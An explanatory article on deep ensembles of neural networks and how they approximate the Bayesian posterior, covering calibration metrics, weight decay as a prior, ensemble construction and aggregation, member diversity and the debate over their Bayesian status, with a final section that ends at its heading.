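# Deep ensembles as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior: construction, weight decay and ensemble size

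## What is the posterior that a deep ensemble is meant to approximate?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called *members*, that have the same architecture and are trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 as a practical way to measure how much to trust a prediction, with more disagreement between members meaning less trust. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it the de facto gold standard for this purpose, but add that its lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

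The original proposal for deep ensembles was explicitly non-Bayesian. Researchers have since interpreted the members as a low-compute approximation to the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the networks that remain plausible given the data.

### A classifier and its weights

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its input, x, is a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the *weights*, then sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The letter w stands for all the weights together, often many millions of them. The last layer produces one number per class, the *logits*, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

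p(c | x, w) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_c is the logit of class c. A logit of 2 for dog and 0 for cat gives dog a probability of 0.88. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises that to 0.98, so scaling up the logits increases the probability of the same predicted class.

Training starts from random weights and N labelled examples. The *cross-entropy loss* is the sum, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Gradient descent lowers this loss by changing the weights in many small steps. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, describe a network with fixed weights as a probabilistic model of the labels. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the observed labels is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is minus the cross-entropy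 loss. Lowering the loss therefore makes the observed labels more probable under the model, and the weights that minimise it are the *maximum likelihood* estimate.

### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so it cannot measure how good the probabilities are. *Negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which can, is the cross-entropy computed on test examples not used in training, usually averaged over them. The *Brier score* sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, where the correct class counts as 1 and every other class as 0. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divides this sum by the number of classes. Some authors do not, which doubles the score for a two-class problem, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

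*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures something narrower, the match between confidence (the probability of the top class) and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. To compute ECE, sort the n test predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the number of predictions n_b in the bin:

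ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 photos, half of them cats, and each gets 80 right. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.80, and the other always gives it 0.99. A third classifier gives each class 0.50 on every photo and is right half the time.

| Probability of the chosen class | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
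| 0.80 (well calibrated) | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 80% | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 (uninformative) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each mistake by the overconfident classifier adds 4.6 to its total NLL, against 1.6 for a mistake by the calibrated one. Twenty such mistakes are enough to make its NLL worse than that of the classifier that carries no information. The overconfident classifier still has the better Brier score of the two, because a single mistake adds at most 1.

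The bottom row also shows why a low ECE proves little by itself. NLL and the Brier score are *proper scoring rules*, which means that the expected score is best only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If dog is the right answer 80% of the time, a classifier that assigns probability q to dog has an expected NLL of −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.8. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and as Gillis and Trappenberg note, it also changes with the choice of bins.

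Large image classifiers were long usually overconfident. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggested, without claiming causal proof, that a big network soon classifies nearly every training example correctly, after which training can lower the loss only by raising confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that current image classifiers are consistently underconfident on data like their training data.

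### From one set of weights to all of them

Ordinary training returns a single w. Plenty of other settings would fit the training labels about as well and give different answers on new photos, and nothing in the one trained network reveals this. The Bayesian approach keeps every setting and attaches a probability to each. It begins with a *prior*, p(w), a distribution over weights that the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The *likelihood*, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

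p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, the *evidence*, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw. It makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. To predict the label y of a new input x, average the predictions of all possible networks in proportion to their posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This integral is the *posterior predictive distribution*, which an ensemble's averaged output is meant to approximate. Blundell and colleagues point out that the integral is itself an ensemble with infinitely many members.

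Let a network with only one weight, w, give an animal a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)) of being a dog, where x is some measurement of the animal. Suppose w can only be 0, 1 or 3, each with prior probability 1/3, and the training data consist of one dog with x = 1. The three weights give that label probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95, so dividing by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.23, 0.33 and 0.44. For a new animal with x = 2, the most probable weight, w = 3, gives dog a probability of 0.998. Averaging the predictions of all three weights, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives a posterior predictive probability of 0.84, which is much more sensible because one dog is little evidence. After ten dogs with x = 1, the posterior probability of w = 3 is 0.93 and the averaged prediction is 0.99.

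### Missing knowledge and noisy labels

The gap between 0.998 and 0.84 comes from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the labels or measurements, and more data does not reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on 100 photos of dogs and one of a cat. It will fail on many cats, but more cat photos would fix this, so the uncertainty is epistemic. If some photos are so blurred that the people who labelled them had to guess, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because another million blurred photos would leave the next one just as hard to label.

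A single network's output mixes ambiguity in the input with uncertainty about which network is right. A probability of 0.5 for dog may reflect a blurred photo or an unfamiliar animal. The posterior lets the modeller see how the plausible networks differ. If all of them give 0.5, the photo is ambiguous. If half give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the training data don't determine which networks are right.

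Uncertainty is usually divided into its aleatoric and epistemic parts using *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when a prediction is certain and largest when all labels are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions measures the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two, the *mutual information* between label and weights, measures the epistemic part. Total uncertainty is 0.693 in both cases above. When every network gives 0.5, all of it is aleatoric. When the networks disagree, the average entropy is only 0.056 and the remaining 0.637 is epistemic.

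Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, if the model also received a recording of the animal's voice, many blurred photos would become easy to label, so their "irreducible" uncertainty would be reducible.

### The weight penalty as a prior

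Ordinary training never computes a posterior, but it does search for the maximum of one. Practitioners usually add to the loss a penalty proportional to ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. This is called an L2 penalty, or *weight decay*, because it makes each step of gradient descent shrink every weight by a small fraction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the practical reason for it. An overfitted network often has many large weights that nearly cancel one another and slightly reduce the training error. With the penalty, a weight stays small unless a larger value lowers the original loss by more than it raises the penalty.

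Bayes' rule leads to the same penalty from another direction. Take the logarithm of the posterior:

log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D)

The evidence does not depend on w, so it has no effect on where the peak lies. The log-likelihood is minus the cross-entropy loss. That leaves the prior. Suppose it gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic, so log p(w) equals −‖w‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant. Flip the signs, and the weights at the peak of the posterior are the ones that minimise

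Σ_i −log p(y_i | x_i, w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²)

This is cross-entropy, summed over the training examples, plus a penalty on the squared weights. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) gives the same derivation. The minimiser is the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. A narrower prior gives a heavier penalty. The factor in front of ‖w‖² is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 50 for σ = 0.1. Anyone who trains with weight decay is looking for a MAP estimate, even without a prior in mind, and in practice finds a local peak of the posterior. This estimate is a single point, so it doesn't capture the posterior's width. In the one-weight example, the MAP estimate is w = 3, which gives the unreasonable prediction of 0.998.

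A posterior is therefore defined only for a dataset together with an architecture, a model of the labels and a prior. In a deep ensemble, the weight decay setting determines the prior. Researchers disagree about how good that prior is. Gillis and Trappenberg call the choice under-examined. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, defend the plain Gaussian, citing several recent papers in which Bayesian networks with such simple priors reached state-of-the-art results. Weight decay also affects calibration, which Guo and colleagues found kept improving in their 110-layer ResNet as they increased weight decay well past the point of best accuracy.

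### Why nobody computes the integral

In the one-weight example the evidence was a sum of three terms. With a million weights and the same three allowed values there would be 3^1,000,000 terms, a number more than 477,000 digits long, and each term would take a full pass through the training data. Real weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral. This integral can be solved exactly for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but Blundell and colleagues note that the functional form of a neural network rules this out. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the posterior often has many separate peaks, so a careful description of one may miss most of the others.

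We can approximate the predictive integral without computing the evidence, p(D), by averaging the predictions of a few hundred sets of weights drawn at random from the posterior. Drawing these samples is difficult. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* does it with a random walk through weight space that, over a long enough run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk requires only the product p(D | w) p(w), because p(D) cancels in the ratio of the posterior densities at two points.

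Sampling from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo can be very slow. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites the largest experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most trusted version, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Some chains took more than 60 million passes through the data to converge, and other researchers later doubted that even these had fully explored the posterior.

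Some samplers accept a small error to run faster, and they have improved a good deal. Sommer and Rügamer report that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training. In one of their examples, a ResNet with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, sampling reached an average log-probability of −0.26 on the test labels, against −0.30 for a deep ensemble. They chose their examples to argue for sampling, and the largest network they list as sampled in full has 73 million weights, far fewer than a large language model.

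Other methods approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. *Variational inference* chooses a family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and finds the member closest to the posterior. *Monte Carlo dropout* averages the results of several passes, each with a random share of the network's units switched off, which amounts to variational inference with one particular family. The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around a MAP estimate, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss curves there. In their usual forms, all three describe the neighbourhood of a single peak. A deep ensemble collects MAP estimates from separate training runs, so it can reach several peaks, but it carries no information about their widths.

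## How is a deep ensemble built, and why do its members differ?

Running an ordinary training script a few times with different random seeds produces several MAP estimates. People had long averaged the predictions of such networks to raise accuracy, for example in ImageNet image-classification contests. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, asked whether averaging also yields good uncertainty estimates. Their recipe, published at NeurIPS in 2017, has changed little since.

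### The 2017 recipe

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Make M copies of one architecture and draw the starting weights of each at random. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy on the full training set, with the examples in its own random order. The copies never interact, so they can train in parallel on separate machines.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that raise the loss) to the training data.
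5. Average the members' predictions with equal weights.

Classifiers need no change at step 1, because cross-entropy already qualifies. Regression, where the label is a number, does need one. The usual squared error trains a network to output a single value, which carries no information about how far off it may be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and trained it to minimise the NLL of a Gaussian:

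½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A large error adds much more to the loss when the predicted variance is small, but a larger predicted variance raises the first term on every example. For a given error, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict a larger variance where its errors tend to be larger.

Step 3 departs from the older practice of bootstrapping, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. Bootstrapping made results worse in their experiments. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

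For step 4, they computed how the loss changes with each input value and moved every value by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The experiments used an ε of 1% of the input's range. Adding the loss at x′ to the loss at x makes the predictions vary more smoothly around the training points. This helped on MNIST's handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, it helped a single network slightly and made less difference as M grew. It gave no significant gain on the regression tasks. Later work usually leaves out the extra loss term.

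The recipe does not include weight decay. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention a prior over the weights only as a possible extension, in case the regression networks overfit. Adding an L2 penalty is now common. For example, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) uses one in its ensembles of 100 networks that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

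Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian for another reason besides the missing prior. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is the true one, and it averages over many settings only because the data have not yet identified it. An ensemble combines several networks into a predictor that none of them could represent alone. They expected ensembles to work better when no single network of the chosen architecture is right, as is usually the case in practice.

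### What the first experiments found

Each ensemble had five small regression networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. The table gives the average test NLL on four of the ten datasets. For the first column of results, the networks were trained on squared error, and the variance came from the spread of their five predictions. The last column repeats the figures from the original Monte Carlo dropout paper.

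| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 2.89 |

Most of the improvement comes from the learned variance. Using five such networks instead of one helps further, but on most of these datasets the gain is close to or smaller than the variation between data splits. The spread of five point predictions is a poor substitute for the learned variance because it leaves out the noise in the labels. On a dataset of songs and their release years, intervals based on this spread that should have contained 80% of the test values contained only 20%. The spread was enough on a ship-propulsion dataset, where the squared-error ensemble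 scored −5.68 against −5.63 for the full recipe.

The ensemble's better NLL sometimes came with worse point predictions. On the energy data, its root mean squared error was 2.09, against 1.66 for Monte Carlo dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training on NLL rather than squared error.

Ensembling gave clearer gains in classification. On ImageNet, a single Inception network misclassified 22.2% of test photos and had an NLL of 0.959. With five networks, these fell to 19.1% and 0.809, and with ten, to 18.7% and 0.789. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters, where any confident answer is wrong. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose much faster as they added networks to the ensemble than as they added dropout samples. For some letters, Monte Carlo dropout still gave nearly all the probability to one digit.

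### Combining the predictions

For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' softmax probabilities:

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m)

If three members give a photo probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of showing a dog, the ensemble gives 0.6.

In regression each member predicts a Gaussian, and the average of M Gaussians is a *mixture*, which may have several humps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced it with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

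μ* = (1/M) Σ_m μ_m

σ*² = (1/M) Σ_m (σ_m² + μ_m²) − μ*²

The second formula can be rearranged into the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. The first term is the noise that the members predict, and the second is the disagreement between them. Suppose three members forecast temperatures of 17, 20 and 23 degrees, with variances of 4, 3 and 2. The ensemble's mean is 20. The average variance is 3 and the variance of the means is 6, so the total is 9 and the standard deviation is 3 degrees. The single Gaussian is convenient but can mislead. If half the members predict 10 degrees and half predict 30, all with small variances, it peaks at 20, to which every member assigns low probability.

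### Measuring disagreement

The entropy split from the previous section applies directly to an ensemble, with an average over the M members in place of the average over the posterior. For the three members above:

| | Probability of dog | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 0.611 |
| Average of the three entropies | | 0.536 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.6 | 0.673 |

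Of the total of 0.673 nats, 0.536 counts as aleatoric, and the remaining 0.137 measures the members' disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from each member's prediction to the ensemble's. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The sum is exactly M times the entropy difference, here 3 × 0.137 = 0.41.

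McAfee and Barnes measure disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the example this is 0.06 for dog and 0.06 for cat, or 0.12 in total. Whatever the true label, the ensemble's Brier score (summed over the two classes, without dividing by two) is lower than the members' average score by exactly this amount. If the photo shows a dog, the members score 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, an average of 0.44, and the ensemble scores 0.32. If it shows a cat, the average is 0.84 and the ensemble scores 0.72. Ensembling therefore improves the score most on the inputs where members disagree most, and the gain can be calculated without labels. In McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts, disagreement rose reliably as climate change moved the inputs away from the training data, while the members' average entropy became a less reliable signal.

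### Averaging logits instead

Many practitioners average the members' logits and then apply the softmax. A member's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant, so this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one. If three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, averaging the logits gives 0.642, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.600. The difference is larger when one member gives a probability close to 0 or 1. If the first member's 0.9 becomes 0.999, averaging the probabilities gives 0.633, but averaging the logits gives 0.896. With logit averaging, a single member that gives a class almost no probability can bring the ensemble's probability for that class close to zero.

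Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that, under both rules, the combined prediction has an NLL no higher than the members' average NLL for every input and every possible label. For probability averaging, this follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For logit averaging, the logarithm of the geometric mean equals the average of the logarithms. The geometric means of the class probabilities add up to at most one, so rescaling them to sum to one never lowers any of them.

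In the example, if the photo shows a dog, the members' average NLL is 0.607, compared with 0.511 for probability averaging and 0.443 for logit averaging. If it shows a cat, the figures are 1.192, 0.916 and 1.028. Both rules have a lower NLL than the members' average in either case, but which rule does better depends on the label.

Razafindralambo and colleagues studied a family of averages with a parameter r, in which r = 0 is logit averaging, r = 1 is probability averaging, and the extremes take the smallest or largest probability for each class. The guarantee always holds only for r from 0 to 1. When they trained ensembles of ten networks on three datasets, neither logit nor probability averaging was best on all of them. The best r was about 0.3 to 0.5 on skin-lesion images with very unequal class sizes, 0.6 to 1 on film reviews, and 1.2 to 1.6 on the 100-class photos of CIFAR-100.

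Calibration is one reason for this. The top probability of an average can never exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. In the example, the members' confidences in their own preferred class are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, an average of 0.73, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.6. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that averaged predictions were consistently less confident than individual ones for sets of 30 networks on three image datasets. Averaging therefore corrects overconfidence, but it makes the ensemble underconfident when its members are well calibrated, and more underconfident than its members when they are already underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that current image classifiers are often underconfident, so averaging their probabilities may hurt calibration even while it improves accuracy.

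Averaging logits keeps more of the members' confidence than averaging probabilities does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a case where it is exactly right. Two models hold separate pieces of evidence, each worth odds of 4 to 1, but each model overconfidently reports 16 to 1, doubling its logit. Averaging the logits gives 16 to 1, which is the correct combined odds of 4 × 4. But members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data, so their agreement is not separate evidence, and the case fits them only loosely.

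In an experiment with less similar members, *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks trained on different types of input from the same recordings. Logit averaging had the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Probability averaging had the lowest. Calibrating the members before averaging closed part of the gap, which suggests that some of logit averaging's advantage comes from members with badly scaled probabilities.

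### Why separate runs reach different networks

The training loss of a neural network is *non-convex*, with many low regions separated by higher ones. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting weights, so runs with different starting weights can end in different regions. If the loss had a single lowest point, as it does for a linear model with an L2 penalty, every run would end there and the members would be identical.

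Networks with different weights can make identical predictions. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the function the network computes. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10^64 such orderings. An ensemble of reordered copies would predict no better than a single network, so testing whether members really differ requires comparing their outputs.

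Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks saved at various points along a single training run with networks trained from different starting points. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated parts of the work on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For every pair of networks, they measured the similarity of the weights and the fraction of test images the two labeled differently. Networks from a single run had similar weights and mostly agreed on the labels. Networks from different starting points had nearly perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed far more often.

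They also tested whether one training run could supply enough variety with better sampling. They generated further networks around each trained network by stepping in random directions, applying dropout, and sampling from two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last stage of training. These methods stand in for the Bayesian approximations that describe a single peak of the posterior.

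A network that makes more mistakes has more chances to differ from another, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the network's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Networks sampled from around one solution could gain variety only by losing accuracy. Independently trained networks were both more varied and more accurate, and their lead was greater on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

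The difference grew on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and tested them on the house numbers of SVHN. They drew five networks by each method and added up the KL divergences from the members to their average:

| How the five networks were obtained | Disagreement on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
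| Snapshots along one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 0.034 |

Independent runs are still less varied than they could be. If two classifiers with 90% accuracy on ten classes made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues found less disagreement than unrelated mistakes would produce, so the members share some of their errors, and averaging cannot remove an error that all of them make.

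The low-loss valleys are connected. The loss rises steeply on a straight line between two trained networks, but Fort and colleagues, following earlier researchers, could find a curved path between them along which the loss stayed low while the predictions changed. The members are therefore distinct because they compute different functions. Gillis and Trappenberg reach a compatible conclusion in their 2026 survey, where they find the strongest uncertainty estimates among methods that cover several of these solutions.

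Allen-Zhu and Li offer one account of how the members' functions differ, which *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites to explain its own results with language models. In their account, many examples contain several features, any one of which is enough to classify them. For example, a cat is recognisable by its ears or by its whiskers. A single network tends to learn one such feature and then has little left to gain from the others. Another network, with a different starting point, may happen to learn a different feature, and the ensemble can use both.

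This account implies that members must train separately, and experiments support this. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) reports that training several networks together, with one loss on their averaged softmax outputs, worked less well than training them separately, partly because the gradients were less stable. The jointly trained networks also made rather similar predictions. Kim and colleagues found that ten language models trained as one system had a loss only 0.02 lower than a single model's.

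### Starting weights, data order and other sources of variety

A random seed normally controls both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fort and colleagues varied them separately and found that both made the ensemble members differ, with the starting weights contributing more. Data order mattered more at high learning rates, where each batch moves the weights further. On graphics processors, even runs with identical starting weights and batches gave slightly different predictions, because the arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

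Kim and colleagues got a somewhat different result for language models with 300 million weights, trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and changing the data order helped slightly more. The final loss also varied almost as much between runs when they changed only the starting weights (standard deviation 0.0076) or only the data order (0.0072) as when they changed both (0.0082). Training appears to amplify any small difference, so a second source of randomness adds little. The two studies differ on the ranking, but they used very different networks, and Fort and colleagues counted differing labels while Kim and colleagues measured the ensemble's loss.

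*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that neither seed affected accuracy on data like the training data, but that both changed accuracy on unfamiliar data by similar amounts. The change was often at least 10% and in the most extreme case more than 90%. Networks that have similar accuracy on an ordinary test set may therefore behave very differently on unfamiliar data, where an ensemble's disagreement is most useful.

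A trained network depends on its sample of training data as well as its random seed, but the members of a deep ensemble all share one dataset, so their disagreement leaves out the variation due to the data. To measure this variation, Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, made up to 25 randomly reweighted versions of each training set, trained an ensemble on each version, and split the total disagreement into a part due to seeds and a part due to the data. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a news-classification task and 66% on a skin-lesion dataset with 900 training images. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered between 84% and 98% of the seed part.

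Jain and Bates take this as a theoretical justification of deep ensembles, because they also prove that the reweighting method gives the right Bayesian answer when there is enough data. The proof assumes that exactly one setting of the weights is correct and that training finds the best fit. The seed would then make no difference, so the proof does not cover the randomness from the seed, which dominated their measurements. They acknowledge that the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. The measurements do not depend on the proof, and they suggest that a deep ensemble misses more of the uncertainty when the dataset is small.

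Researchers have also tried to make ensemble members differ on purpose. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) compares networks trained with eight kinds of *data augmentation*, random alterations of the training images such as added noise. Each kind shifted the networks' internal representations in a different direction, and ensembling two networks helped more when their directions differed more. Networks trained with very weak alterations differed no more than networks trained with different seeds.

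The scale of the starting weights also affects how much members disagree, at least in ensembles whose members share most of their weights to save memory. *LoMETab* (2026) tests such ensembles on tabular data. Members with very similar starting weights predicted different labels in about 1% of cases or fewer. Accuracy generally improved as the starting weights spread out and the members disagreed more.

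But more disagreement between members does not always improve an ensemble. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports on ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Raising the variance of the starting weights made the members slightly more diverse but did not improve the ensemble's images. Ensembling improved image quality most when the individual models were weak, and it made the images worse with the strongest models.

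## In what sense does the ensemble approximate the posterior?

Researchers still disagree about whether to call deep ensembles Bayesian. A more definite question underlies the disagreement: which parts of the posterior an ensemble captures and which it leaves out.

### An equal mixture of point masses

Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, write the approximation down for regression. Each member trains with an L2 penalty, so it ends at a local peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior. They then replace the whole posterior with M spikes, one at each of these MAP estimates:

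p(w | D) ≈ q(w) = (1/M) Σ_m δ(w − w_m)

The symbol δ stands for a *point mass*, a distribution with all its probability on a single setting of the weights. Putting q into the posterior predictive integral turns the integral into a sum:

∫ p(y | x, w) q(w) dw = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, w_m)

This is the averaging rule from the 2017 recipe, so the Bayesian interpretation requires no change to training or prediction. It does require q to resemble the posterior, and Hoffmann and Elster themselves call the approximation crude.

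One weakness is that every spike gets the same weight. Suppose a posterior has two peaks of equal height, one three times as wide as the other, so the wide peak holds three quarters of the probability. Networks at the narrow peak give a photo a 0.9 probability of showing a dog, and networks at the wide peak give it 0.3. The posterior predictive probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. If training runs end at each peak equally often, a large ensemble gives 0.60.

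The other weakness is that a spike has no width, so the ensemble gives no probability to weights close to a MAP estimate, even though they often fit the data almost as well.

### The case for covering several modes

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that these defects matter little compared with what the ensemble gets right. They treat the predictive integral as a numerical integration problem with very few points, typically 10 to 100 networks. Each point should therefore lie where the posterior has plenty of mass and compute a different function from the others. Fort and colleagues found that separate training runs produce functions that differ far more than those sampled from around a single peak. On this view the points need not be random draws from the posterior, and exact draws might even be worse, because a small set of them could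 include near-duplicates or improbable settings.

They illustrate this with a small regression problem, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with ten chains of 500 samples each as the reference. They compared it with an ensemble of 50 networks and a variational approximation with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Adding networks brought the ensemble much closer to the reference. Drawing more samples from the variational approximation barely reduced its distance from the reference, and it remained overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, reports a similar result on another small problem. The ensemble did better than simple variational inference because its members reached several modes, but its mean and standard deviation still clearly differed from those of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

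Wilson and Izmailov defend equal weights by arguing that the members have similar losses and that the posterior probably has a similar shape around each of them, so the true weights should be nearly equal. They did not measure those weights, but Jordahn and colleagues provide some indirect support. They fitted the mixing weights of image-classifier ensembles to maximise predictive performance on held-out data, and the fitted weights were almost exactly uniform. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal, they scored 0.99997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100. The weights that predict best need not match the posterior's probability masses, but equal weighting evidently loses very little predictive performance in practice.

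Wilson and Izmailov also reject the argument that an ensemble combines models whereas Bayesian averaging chooses among them. The members all come from one architecture, so each is already included in the full Bayesian average. More broadly, they object to how the label "Bayesian" is applied. Every practical method for neural networks approximates the posterior, and variational inference and the Laplace approximation are called Bayesian even though they often approximate it less closely than an ensemble does. This argument about naming is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether the ensemble's spread has the right size.

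### A linear model, where the spread vanishes

Take a model with one weight, y = wx plus noise. The prior on w has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The data are four observations at x = 1, with labels 1.1, 0.7, 1.4 and 0.8. For this model Bayes' rule has an exact solution:

posterior variance = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

posterior mean = 0.2 × (1.1 + 0.7 + 1.4 + 0.8) = 0.8

Each member of an ensemble trained on the same data minimises ½ Σ (y_i − w)² + ½ w². This loss is a parabola with its only minimum at w = 0.8, so every member ends there, wherever it started. The ensemble therefore has zero spread, whatever its size.

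The error grows away from the data. At x = 3, the posterior variance of wx is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, and adding the noise variance gives a predictive variance of 2.8. The ensemble's predictive variance is only 1, all of it from the noise. With no data, the posterior variance of w would equal the prior variance of 1, but every member would converge to w = 0, so the ensemble's epistemic variance would again be zero.

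Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove the general version for linear regression, which is that the training data alone determine every member unless the modeller adds something random to each member's loss, such as a prior function. They concede that the example is a little contrived, since the loss of a deep network is not convex. Wilson and Izmailov also grant that an ensemble is often a silly approximation when the posterior has a single mode, but argue that neural networks have far more modes than anyone will find by retraining.

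The spread of an ensemble depends on how many different solutions training can reach, while the spread of the posterior depends on how much uncertainty remains after seeing the data. In deep networks the two may well rise and fall together, but nothing in the way ensembles are built ensures that they do.

### Where a very large ensemble ends up

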